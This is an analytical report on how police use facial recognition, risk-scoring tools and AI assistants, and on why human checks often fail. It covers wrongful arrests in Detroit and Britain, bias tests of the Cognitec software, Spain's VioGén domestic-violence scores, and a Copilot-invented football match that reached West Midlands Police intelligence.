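Many police departments already forbid arrests based on facial recognition alone. Under Jacksonville Beach's policy, for instance, results are "strictly investigative leads" and officers are to rely on the agency's own identification. But the policy doesn't specify what that identification requires, so an officer could show the candidate's photograph to a witness and believe he had complied.

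Detroit had the same problem. Its 2019 policy limited facial recognition searches to violent crimes and home invasions and did not allow a match to be the sole basis for an arrest. Police still arrested Woodruff in 2023, after a facial recognition search and a photo line-up. Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongfully arrested in 2020, officers now need evidence beyond a facial recognition lead and a line-up to request a warrant. Indiana has a similar rule in state law.

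This rule addresses correlation neglect directly, because a line-up alone is no longer enough support for the search that produced it. The rule would probably have stopped the warrant for Dillon, unless the investigator had found more evidence. But it doesn't guarantee that the further evidence is independent. A detective might count his own comparison of the photographs, or a second witness who has seen the same line-up.

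A court may face this question in the Osorio case. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled that police cannot arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The ruling lets the lawsuit continue but doesn't decide whether the detective is liable. The quoted words also leave open whether a line-up containing the software's candidate counts as corroboration.

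Detroit now searches far less often. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* gives these figures:

| Year | Searches |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 136 |
| 2023 | 100 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 9 |

The settlement probably contributed to the fall, but it can't explain all of it, since searches were already declining before 2024. Lawsuits and bad publicity may also have made officers more cautious. With fewer searches, police have fewer chances to arrest a lookalike, but each search isn't necessarily safer. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead, which may reflect stricter standards, poor images or suspects who weren't in the database.

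The ACLU's list contains no wrongful arrest in Detroit after 2023. This is encouraging, but it would be likely even if the new rules had not reduced the risk of each search. Detroit made 100 searches in 2023 and has one known wrongful arrest from that year. If each search still had a 1% chance of leading to a wrongful arrest, the chance of none in the 37 searches of 2024 and 2025 would be 69%.

The figures also don't show whether the change has made crimes harder to solve. Victoria Camille, a member of the police oversight board, welcomes the low number of searches and wants facial recognition to be a last resort. To test her view, Detroit could compare how many similar crimes it solved before and after the change, and check how many of the earlier searches led to convictions that rested on other evidence.

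## Facial recognition searches by British police

Every police force in Britain can search the same national collection of photographs, whereas forces in the United States search different databases under different rules. In Britain, two people should check each result before anyone acts on it. When tests showed that the software was biased, police and the government argued that these checks would protect the public.

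### The search and its two checks

The Police National Database contains about 19 million custody images, the photographs that police take of people they have detained. Officers can search it for someone seen in CCTV footage, a doorbell video or a social media post. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), a specially trained operator should then examine the faces that the search returns. If the operator confirms a match, the investigating officer should also review it and consider the other evidence. The result counts only as intelligence, so investigators must look for corroboration before they act.

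*The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that police made 3,360 facial recognition searches in 2014 and nearly 20,000 in 2021. The number rose to 85,000 in 2022, after a software upgrade, and forces now make more than 300,000 requests a year. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) reports that searches helped identify 127 suspects in the August 2024 riots, as well as a man who admitted burgling 79 properties.

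The two checks are not fully independent, because both people compare the same photographs and the officer knows that a trained colleague has already confirmed the match. That knowledge may lead the officer to accept a weaker resemblance, as in the experiment by Howard and colleagues.

### How the laboratory tested the software

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, tested the database's search software, made by the German company Cognitec. In the test, described in the NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. They searched for these faces among about 180,000 custody images from London's Metropolitan Police (the Met), with equal numbers of women and men from Asian, Black and White groups.

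In 3,513 searches, the database included another photograph of the same volunteer, and the software ranked that photograph first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches, the database contained no photograph of the volunteer, so any face the software returned was someone else's.

A similarity threshold removes faces with low scores, but it can also remove the right person if their two photographs look different enough. The first three columns below come from the test, and the last two are the author's calculation for 1,000 searches in which 400 of the people are in the database.

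| Threshold | Right person found, if in the database | Wrong face returned, if not | Right person found in 1,000 searches | Searches for an absent person that return a wrong face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 368 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 390 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 396 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 398 | 79 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 399 | 196 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds 22 more people and adds one search with a false result. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 finds one more person and adds 117 such searches.

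The false results were very unevenly distributed:

| Volunteers | Wrong face returned at 0.90 | At 0.80 | At 0.70 | Right person found at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.0% | 0.04% | 11.6% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 0.0% | 4.0% | 43.7% | 97.9% |
| Black | 0.0% | 5.5% | 51.0% | 86.9% |

At 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The difference between White volunteers and the other two groups is far too large to be due to chance, but the ratio of 5.5 to 0.04 is imprecise because the standard error of the White figure is as large as the figure itself. An error that large suggests that all the false results among White volunteers came from one person.

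A false result harms the person whose custody image the software returns, who usually belongs to the same demographic group as the unknown person in the footage. The NPL estimated who would appear first in false results if the people police searched for had the same ethnic and gender profile as those they arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would account for 27% of these false results and about 7% of the arrests in the calculation, while white men would account for 29% of the false results and 69% of the arrests. The real proportions will differ, because the test database had equal numbers from each group.

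The test was also easier than police work because the volunteers' photographs were mostly clear and the real database is about 100 times larger than the test database. The real database therefore contains more lookalikes, so police searches probably return more false candidates than the test did at the same threshold.

The NPL did not test whether operators would reject the false candidates. Even operators who are good at this may not remove the bias. Suppose the two checks together stop nine out of ten false results in every group. At a threshold of 0.80, 10,000 searches per group for people who aren't in the database would still leave 55 false matches for Black people, 40 for Asian people and fewer than one for White people. The ratio between the groups would be the same as without the checks. To close the gap, operators would have to be much better at rejecting false matches of Black and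 Asian people than of White people.

### Why police lowered the threshold again

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates forces, then ordered a higher threshold. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision a month later. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* dates both the announcement of the higher threshold and its reversal to November 2024.

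According to the council's documents, the higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. It also greatly reduced the bias, but the council concluded that it "had a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

That conclusion depends on how many of the lost matches were correct. If police images were as clear as the NPL's and the new threshold was no higher than 0.90, at least 92% of the correct matches should have stayed above it. Correct matches could then have made up only about 15 of the original 56 percentage points, and most of what forces lost would have been false leads. But CCTV images are often poor, so the right person may get a low score too. In that case, the higher threshold would have removed many real suspects from the results. Forces could have settled the question by checking what happened to the people identified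 in earlier searches, but few keep the necessary records.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Met's facial recognition, asks whether the technology is useful only if its users accept the bias. Not necessarily, because better software can find more of the right people without returning more of the wrong ones. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* describes versions of the Cognitec software newer than the one police were using. The Home Office has chosen a replacement from another company, Idemia, and says the new software can run without significant differences between groups. The Home Office expected police to start using it in 2026 but now plans to make it available in 2027.

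The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. However, the Home Office says that at the threshold police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the NPL's test, the rate reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 and below, so the police threshold was probably in the range where the bias is substantial.

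The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), didn't know about this for over a year. Deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (5 December 2025) that the office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

### Alvi Choudhury

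In January 2026 Hampshire police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton. Thames Valley Police suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. Choudhury says he had never been to Milton Keynes and was working at the time of the burglary, but that the officers at his door weren't interested. He spent about ten hours in custody before Thames Valley officers interviewed him. When they showed him a picture of the suspect, he asked whether it looked anything like him, and the officers laughed about the lack of resemblance. He went home at around 2 a.m.

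Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error* lists the differences Choudhury saw. The suspect looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin, a bigger nose, smaller lips and no beard. A beard can grow between a burglary and an arrest, but the other differences should have been visible when officers compared the photographs.

Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but denied racial profiling because officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest. The force was treating the officers' decision as separate from any bias in the software, yet they assessed Choudhury's photograph only because the software had selected it. When they accepted the false match, the software's mistake became a shared error. One case can't show whether bias caused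 the false match, since the software also returns lookalikes of White suspects, but the officers' assessment doesn't rule it out.

The interview provided new information, as the conversations in Western Australia did, but only after Choudhury had spent hours in a cell. Before requesting his arrest, Thames Valley Police could have asked where he was during the burglary. An alibi takes time to check, but his employer might have been able to confirm it.

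The search that led police to arrest Choudhury by mistake could find him only because they had kept his photograph from an earlier arrest in 2021. He says that someone attacked him on a night out and that police then mistook him for a suspect. They released him without charge. A judge ruled in 2012 that police were unlawfully keeping photographs of people they released without charge, but forces still kept most of them. According to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, Merseyside Police have about 300,000 custody photographs that are overdue for deletion, and concern about them has kept the force from deploying facial recognition.

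A South Wales case shows that officers don't always follow the software's top match. Wilding reports that the force paid damages in November 2025 to a Black man whom it had wrongly arrested over stalking offences. He was 32nd on the software's candidate list, which ranks faces by their similarity to the suspect. A long list may help an officer find an offender whom the software ranked too low, but it also gives the officer more chances to pick a lookalike.

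As of that month, the council's documents recorded no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. South Wales may have used a local database, but the council also depends on forces to recognise and report their own mistakes. Choudhury learned that facial recognition was involved only after he complained.

### What the inspectors found

In November 2026 the police inspectorate, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), published its report on these searches, having visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* calls the technology a valuable investigative tool when police use it appropriately. But some less experienced investigators didn't understand that they had to corroborate a possible match. According to LBC's *Police custody photos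 wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, inspectors found a few cases in which officers had relied too heavily on a match and taken inappropriate action. Less experienced investigators were also more likely to request searches.

The Home Office surveyed 779 users of the database, or 13% of those eligible. Nearly two thirds couldn't recall any facial recognition training in the past year. Biometric Update also reports that about a third of officers didn't know that a match doesn't meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification. These users should know more about the database than the average investigator. The low response rate makes the percentages uncertain, but the results cast doubt on the first human check as well as the second.

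Forces must audit 1% of their facial recognition records. LBC gives the council's figures for compliance:

| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

These groups cover all 43 forces in England and Wales. Twelve forces met the minimum, of which two audited exactly the required number and ten audited more. Even if every force complied, most mistakes would go undiscovered. If auditors choose files at random, a search that led to a wrongful arrest has a 1% chance of being audited.

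Use of the technology also varied widely. Between April 2025 and March 2026, two forces each made over 25,000 requests, while several made fewer than 1,000. Because records were so poor, forces generally couldn't show that the searches had improved their performance, and the inspectorate couldn't establish whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

Amanda Blakeman, who leads the NPCC's work on the database, replied that police were already working on training and oversight, and that investigators must make further checks before acting on a match. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch wants stricter limits, but accepts that there may be a place for these searches if the law restricts them as it does the use of DNA and fingerprints.

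The ICO's audits reached similar conclusions. *Facial recognition in policing* (August 2026) reports on five audits, which produced 107 recommendations. Forces accepted all of them at least in part. Compliance with data protection law was generally better for live facial recognition than for retrospective searches, although live use has caused more public controversy.

The audit of the Met followed in November. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the ICO made 18 recommendations for retrospective searches, three of them urgent, and 11 for live use, none of them urgent. The ICO still rated both uses "reasonable", meaning that procedures are adequate but need some improvement. The audits mainly examined how forces manage data, so the rating doesn't measure how often officers identify the right person.

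### Deciding on the street

With live facial recognition, an officer has only moments to decide whether to stop someone before they walk away. An investigator with a retrospective match can take days to look for other evidence. But an officer responding to a live alert can talk to the person immediately, as police in Western Australia did after their wrong alerts.

According to the Home Office, the NPL found that the live system used by the Met had an 89% chance of recognising someone on the watchlist. At worst, it falsely matched one passer-by in 6,000 to a watchlist of 10,000 images. At that rate, three million faces would produce 500 false alerts. The Met reported a false alert rate of 0.0003% from more than three million faces, or about ten false alerts. It also made 962 arrests using live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025, apparently the same period. If each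 arrest followed a separate correct alert, no more than about 1% of alerts were false. That is a good result, but it doesn't count the people on the watchlist whom the system missed, who made up 11% of those it should have flagged in the NPL's test.

Police had stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, near London Bridge on 23 February 2024, some months before that period. The software had matched him to a watchlist image of his brother. Comparing the two faces again was unlikely to reveal the mistake, since close relatives can look very similar to both people and software. In the NPL's Cognitec test, a pair of identical twins received similarity scores as high as two photographs of one person normally do.

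According to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*, Thompson showed officers several identity documents, but they repeatedly demanded his fingerprints, inspected him for scars and tattoos, and threatened to arrest him during a stop that lasted over 20 minutes. This is the claimants' account, although the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026) also says that officers threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. They let him go without taking him into custody, unlike the officers who arrested Choudhury. But an innocent person should not have to give fingerprints to overcome a false alert when his documents already show who he is.

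### What the court decided

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in the High Court and lost on 21 April 2026. The judges rejected their argument that the policy gave officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The policy allows live facial recognition only in crime hotspots, in places where missing people may be, in security operations such as those at major events, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present. It also sets rules for watchlists and requires senior officers to authorise deployments.

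The judges examined the policy that the Met adopted in September 2024, almost seven months after officers stopped Thompson. They found its safeguards against arbitrary use adequate, but they didn't measure how well officers catch false alerts or rule on how officers should respond when someone's documents contradict an alert. The claimants didn't argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the Met had breached its equality duty. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that this narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. Met commissioner Mark Rowley, quoted in Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*, called the ruling a victory for public safety and said that strong safeguards supported the technology. Big Brother Watch is seeking support for an appeal.

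### The planned law and regulator

No single law governs police facial recognition in Britain. Forces have to follow a mixture of data protection, human rights, equality and policing rules. The government consulted on a new framework from December 2025 to February 2026, and in November 2026 it announced that it would include one in its Police Reform Bill. The plan has three main parts:

- Police would have to show that each deployment is proportionate and based on intelligence.
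- Independent tests would have to show that the software doesn't discriminate by age, gender or race.
- A new regulator could pause deployments and would be consulted on a code of practice.

These are still proposals, and the government hasn't explained who could access the data or how long police could keep it. The inspectorate also wants every force to have a policy on retrospective searches by mid-2027, and a national system with mandatory training to be in place by the end of that year.

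Police leaders support clearer rules but want to use the technology more. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for the NPCC, told the High Court that arrests by traditional methods cost 53.9% more in officer hours than those using live facial recognition. The Met later confirmed to Wilding that this figure leaves out the cost of the technology and doesn't account for differences in the offences. Surveys suggest most people support police use. In Home Office research cited by POST, Parliament's research service, 64% were in favour and 11% opposed.

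Critics disagree about how far the law should restrict live facial recognition. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* proposes banning it by default, with exceptions for serious need and independent authorisation. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026) wants it removed from the streets altogether. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reports that police plan to expand its use with cameras in London's West End and Soho, which critics say is premature without regulation.

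The law's effect on retrospective searches will depend largely on whether it covers the threshold as well as the software. At 0.90, the Cognitec software returned no false matches for any group in the NPL's test, although it missed more Black people who were in the database. At 0.80, false matches were much more common for some groups than others. Software could therefore pass a test for false matches at one threshold and produce biased results after police lower it. A regulator could prevent this by approving the threshold along with the software and requiring a new test before any change.

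## Spain's risk scores for domestic violence

Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to decide how much protection to give women who report violence by a partner or former partner. The most dangerous error is to rate a woman's risk too low.

VioGén is a statistical scoring tool. Officers fill in a questionnaire, and the software adds up points and assigns a risk level. The current rules, in the Spanish Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025*, say that the system doesn't use machine learning and that its cut-offs don't change as it runs. Martínez Garay's *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (2025) points out that VioGén therefore falls outside a strict definition of AI. But officers have to accept or change a computer's output, so human oversight can fail in much the same way as with AI.

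### From questionnaire to protection

The officers investigating the complaint fill in the first form, never the woman. They are supposed to compare her account with documents and with what witnesses, relatives and the officers at the scene say. They then mark each risk indicator as present, absent or unknown. Indicators include death threats, weapons, extreme jealousy and the woman's fear that the man may kill her. The form introduced in 2019 had 35 indicators, according to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms.

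Each indicator has a fixed weight:

score = sum of the weights of all indicators marked as present

Eticas gives the cut-offs for an earlier form, which had a maximum score of 77. A score above 21.9 meant medium risk, above 34.7 high and above 45.3 extreme. The developers based that form on 3,907 women who had reported violence in late 2015. They chose cut-offs that would leave few dangerous cases in the lowest level. But they also matched the number of women in each risk level to the protection police could provide, so a woman's level depends partly on police resources.

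The table combines the current rules with the distribution of active cases in 2021. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Share of active cases, 2021 | Main protection | Next reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 87.1% (two levels at the time) | Emergency numbers, safety advice, contact by phone or in person | Within 60 days if a court measure is in force, otherwise 90 |
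| Medium | 12.0% | Occasional checks at her home, workplace and children's school | Within 30 days |
| High | 0.83% | Frequent checks on the man's movements, request for an electronic tag | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | 0.02% | Permanent police protection, intensive monitoring of the man | Within 72 hours |

Only about 14 of the 69,469 active cases in 2021 were at the extreme level.

If the risk is medium or higher, officers first reassess it within 15 days of the initial rating, then at the intervals in the table. They use a second form for these reviews, but return to the first form if the woman makes a new complaint or the man breaches a court order.

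Officers may raise the risk level if they notice signs of danger that the form doesn't cover. They may not lower it, so the level can fall only when new answers produce a lower score. This makes sense if an unnecessary patrol is a smaller mistake than leaving a woman in danger. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues argue that the output of the version in use until 2024 is a good reason to give a woman more protection, but not to jail the man before trial.

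The main score estimates the risk of any new violence, including psychological abuse and breaches of court orders. Since 2019, a separate scale has estimated the risk of very serious or lethal violence. If this second scale flags a case, the judge receives a warning and a recommendation for further assessment.

### What changed in 2025

The current software, VioGén-2, dates from October 2024, and the new police protocol took effect on 1 July 2025 (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure*, 2025). The most visible change was the removal of the lowest risk level, "no apreciado" (no risk detected), which had covered 45% of active cases in 2021. The Interior Ministry acknowledges that the name was a poor fit for cases in which assaults, some of them serious, later took place. Women who would have received that rating are now rated "low".

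VioGén-2 also warns police and judges if the man has a record of violence against other women. Some complex cases now go through a period of extra supervision before police close them. Renaming the lowest level doesn't make anyone safer by itself, and it makes comparisons over time harder because "low" now includes women who used to be in a separate group.

### How often officers change the score

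The figure usually cited is that officers keep the score in 95% of cases. Eticas takes it from a 2014 publication by Zurita Bayona but does not give the period or the number of assessments. Elsewhere, Eticas makes a different claim, that 95% of officers chose not to alter the score. A Jorge Zurita Bayona contributed to the developers' book, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* by González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, so the figure may come from within the project.

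Officials also told the New York Times that police accept the scores about 95% of the time (*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, reprinted in The Star, 2024). This may be the 2014 figure again, which predates the 2019 and 2025 questionnaires.

Even if officers do leave 95% of the scores unchanged, there could be several reasons. They may be deferring to the computer, as Eticas believes, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that some rely on it blindly. But careful officers would also leave 95% of the scores unchanged if 95% were right.

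Officers may also lack the time or information to disagree with the score. Eticas cites a 2020 report that officers relied on it more when the pandemic increased their workload. By 2024, the number of cases under police follow-up had risen to 101,962, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*.

The rules also hide some disagreement. Officers who think a score is too high have to keep it, so they count as agreeing. Officers who think a score is too low could change an answer on the form instead of overriding the result, because police can redo the first form for up to 72 hours before the file goes to court.

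The override rate also doesn't measure whether officers raise the right scores. Suppose 50 of 1,000 women have a score that is too low. One group of officers raises exactly those 50 scores, while another raises 50 at random and corrects two or three of the mistakes. Both groups keep 95% of the scores, so their override rates are the same.

### When the officer supplies the evidence

VioGén depends mostly on what officers record, whereas a radiologist's AI system analyses the scan itself. VioGén can therefore repeat officers' mistakes, even more directly than the sepsis model that used doctors' orders.

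Suppose a man has a mental disorder, but the woman doesn't mention it and the officer doesn't ask. On the earlier form, the disorder would have added 3 points. She should have scored 23, which is medium risk, but she scores 20 and the software rates her risk as low. The officer has to judge whether that rating is right, but he doesn't know about the disorder either, so he has no reason to raise it.

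This is a shared error, even though the software added correctly and the officer considered everything he knew. Under the current rules, the woman would get advice and occasional contact instead of checks at her home, and police might not reassess her risk for two or three months.

The Interior Ministry's protocol says that the tools' accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the data, and that the first assessment strongly influences later ones. It also warns officers that victims may be confused, play down the harm or defend the aggressor. A woman in great danger may therefore give an account that produces a low score.

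A judge may not provide an independent check either. The report that police send to court contains the risk level and the interview answers it is based on, so a judge who treats them as separate evidence counts the same interview twice. It is unclear how much judges rely on the level. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, says in BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* that there are no good answers about how police and others use the tool.

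Evidence from outside the interview, such as complaints by the man's former partners, could correct the error. The woman could also correct it if she knew what police had recorded. Under the protocol, officers should summarise the interview with her to fill gaps, and inform her of her risk level and the main reasons for it. This would be an improvement if officers do it consistently. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that only 35% of the women interviewed knew their score.

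Police could find out how often the first interview misses something important by having a second officer interview a random sample of the women without seeing the first form. Comparing the two forms would reveal errors that can't be detected from the score or the override rate.

### Women killed after a low rating

By 2024, partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment, according to The Star. ABC News later reported 274. Police had used the system for more than 831,500 women by January 2025, so about 3 in 10,000 were killed.

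The New York Times found that 55 (56%) of 98 women whose killings were covered by a judicial review had been rated as negligible or low risk. That share alone doesn't show that the ratings failed, because the two lowest levels contained 94% of active cases in 2015 and 87% in 2021. If the ratings were unrelated to the risk of being killed, roughly 87% to 94% of the killings should have been in those levels.

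On these figures, women rated medium or above were roughly 5 to 13 times as likely to be killed as those rated lower. This is the author's own estimate, and it is rough because active cases may be distributed differently across the risk levels than the ratings women had before they were killed.

The figures for 2014 are worse. Of the 15 women killed that year who had reported their attacker, 14 had one of the two lowest ratings, according to an official report cited by the AI Incident Database. A score unrelated to risk would produce about the same result. But 15 deaths are too few to judge the score, and the questionnaire has changed since.

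An invented example shows how most deaths can occur in the low-risk group even if the score ranks women well:

| Level | Women | Killed per 10,000 | Women killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90,000 | 2 | 18 |
| Medium | 9,000 | 10 | 9 |
| High or extreme | 1,000 | 50 | 5 |
| All | 100,000 | 3.2 | 32 |

Women in the top group are 25 times as likely to be killed as those in the low group, but the low group is so large that it accounts for 18 of the 32 deaths. This is another effect of a low base rate. To reach those 18 women by raising the whole low group's level, police would have to give medium-level protection to 90,000 more women.

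Some of the 18 may have had warning signs that a better interview would have revealed, and missing those signs would still be a mistake. The share of deaths in the low group doesn't show how many such cases there were.

Studies of repeat violence have more cases to work with. Interior Ministry figures reported in The Star show that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported being harmed again. The ratings put the two groups in the right order, but 8% is too high to call negligible.

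The evidence on accuracy is mixed. AlgorithmWatch calls VioGén's performance reasonable, while Eticas cites a 2021 study in which a machine learning method seemed to do better. For the lethal-violence scale, Eticas reports a specificity of 0.60, so the scale flags 40% of cases that don't end in a killing. Eticas gives the sensitivity as 0.084, which is probably a misprint, since a scale that caught only 8% of killings while flagging 40% of other cases would be worse than chance. Eticas also says that the system's developers did most of the research on it.

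### When protection changes the outcome

Police act on the score, so later events don't show what would have happened without police protection. Suppose five of the 1,000 women in the top group would be killed without protection, and protection saves four of them. The death rate falls to 10 per 10,000, the same as in the medium group. A researcher who looked only at deaths would conclude that the score couldn't distinguish the two groups, even though the ranking was correct and the protection worked.

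Closer monitoring can also make the score look better than it is. Police who check on a man more often will probably discover more breaches of court orders, which count as new violence. The same behaviour may go unnoticed in men with lower risk ratings. The data contain only what reaches the authorities, so unreported violence makes a low rating look correct.

Eticas points out that an ordinary control group is impossible for legal and ethical reasons, since police can't withhold protection from women at random. But researchers could compare women just above a cut-off with women just below it. On the earlier form, a score of 21.8 meant low risk and 22.0 meant medium, so the two groups should face almost the same danger but receive different protection. Any difference in later violence would be mainly due to the protection. Researchers would need data from the ministry, which has not often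 given academics access, according to the BBC.

### The case for VioGén and the case against it

Spain's Interior Ministry argues that a common system lets police assess risk quickly and attach specific protection measures to each level. Without it, decisions would depend more on each officer's training and prejudices, a weakness that Eticas also acknowledges. The ministry's *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020) describes the assessment as an aid to a professional's decision. Juan José López-Ossorio, one of VioGén's developers, told ABC News that the tool must keep improving, but that other institutions must too, because risk changes over time. According to AlgorithmWatch, hardly anyone outside the far right thinks things would be better without VioGén.

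Eticas wants the law to require independent audits of systems like VioGén. It offered to audit VioGén confidentially and for free, but the ministry never took up the offer, so Eticas carried out its audit without access to the system's data. In that audit, 80% of the women interviewed reported problems with VioGén. Eticas worked with the Ana Bella Foundation, a survivors' organisation, so these women may not be typical of everyone in the system.

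Some victims' organisations reject the idea of a low rating. They argue that going to the police is itself dangerous because the abuser may see it as a challenge. Their objection is partly compatible with the ministry's position. Police can't guard 100,000 women around the clock, so they need some way to decide who comes first. But the protocol defines "low" relative to other women who have suffered violence, and an officer or judge could easily take it to mean "safe". A rating would be harder to misread if it came with the share of women at that level who report being harmed again. For the two old levels that now make up "low", that share was roughly 11%, if the ministry's figures are weighted by the active cases of 2021.

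## AI in police analysis and intelligence reports

Police also use AI to search case files and write reports. Other people then act on the results, often without seeing the original evidence and sometimes without knowing that AI was involved.

### Linking crimes to one offender

In crime linkage, analysts compare how, where and when offences happened to work out which ones the same person may have committed. It is most useful when the offender has left no DNA or other forensic evidence. An analyst starts with one crime, the "index offence", and searches a database for others with similar behaviour. The behaviour also has to be distinctive, because many offenders behave in the more common ways.

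In Britain, the National Crime Agency's Serious Crime Analysis Section looks for links between serious sexual offences, using a database of about 37,000 cases. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied how the section's analysts use LATIS, an AI tool that the researchers had developed with the agency. LATIS ranks other crimes by the probability that they are linked to the index offence. Coloured cells show how much each of five features contributed to the ranking: similarity of method, distance, time between the crimes, difference in time of day and difference in the victims' ages. Analysts can also open a "behavioural matrix", a grid of the behaviours recorded for each crime, which doesn't use the AI's predictions.

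Six analysts volunteered, three of them senior. Each worked on two or three real crime series, and the 16 sessions in total typically lasted 75 to 120 minutes each. The screen showed the 20 highest-ranked crimes. At least one was linked to the index offence, but nobody in the room knew that. The researchers tracked the analysts' eye movements and mouse clicks, took notes and handed out questionnaires.

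### How the analysts checked the list

The analysts looked most often at the case reference numbers, which they needed to find a crime in other databases. They looked next most often at distance and similarity of method, the two features they knew best. They opened the matrix 279 times, nearly always to compare the index offence with a single crime. Woodhams and colleagues conclude that the analysts used the AI's suggestions selectively and often checked them against behavioural evidence.

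Some analysts did so more than others. One opened the matrix 38 times in one session, while another opened it only once in each of the last two sessions, for 19 and 11 seconds. That analyst may have checked elsewhere, since the eye tracker covered only one screen. The matrix is not fully independent of the AI, because both use the behaviours recorded in the database. If someone recorded a behaviour wrongly, the AI and the matrix could both point to the wrong crime.

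The analysts pointed out one mistake that the researchers hadn't planned, incorrect data in a chart comparing the crimes, and the researchers discarded the results for that chart. This suggests that the analysts were paying attention, although a plausible but wrong link may be harder to spot than a faulty chart.

None of the study's three research questions was about whether the analysts identified the right crimes. Every list contained a real link, so the study also can't show whether the analysts would reject a list without one. Passport officers often failed to reject candidate lists of faces that didn't contain a match. Six analysts are also too few to measure accuracy. Even if all six had found the linked crime, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate of analysts in general would extend down to about 54%. Two researchers also watched the analysts work, which may have made the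 analysts more careful than usual.

### A football match that never took place

Unlike the analysts using LATIS, who knew which suggestions came from AI, police in the West Midlands acted on AI output without knowing it. On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without visiting supporters. According to the Home Secretary's statement in Hansard (2026), Birmingham City Council had excluded them on the advice of a safety advisory group, which acted on a recommendation from West Midlands Police.

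In a written report for the group's meeting on 24 October, the force said that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023. That match never took place, and the claim came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant based on an LLM. The table shows how the false claim passed through the force, based on Guildford (2026), a letter to Parliament from Craig Guildford, the chief constable at the time.

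| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 September | The intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The result went by email to the silver commander, who planned the operation and noted it in his plan. |
| 17 September | The intelligence manager included the match in a briefing to the first "gold" meeting, where senior officers discussed strategy. |
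| 23 October | The match appeared in the report for the safety advisory group. |

The intelligence manager could have caught the error by looking up West Ham's results. A football officer had searched Google for the same information, so comparing the two searches might also have revealed it. The silver commander, the officers at the gold meeting and those who approved the report all could have checked over the next seven weeks. But once the match was in the silver commander's plan, it probably looked like any other police intelligence.

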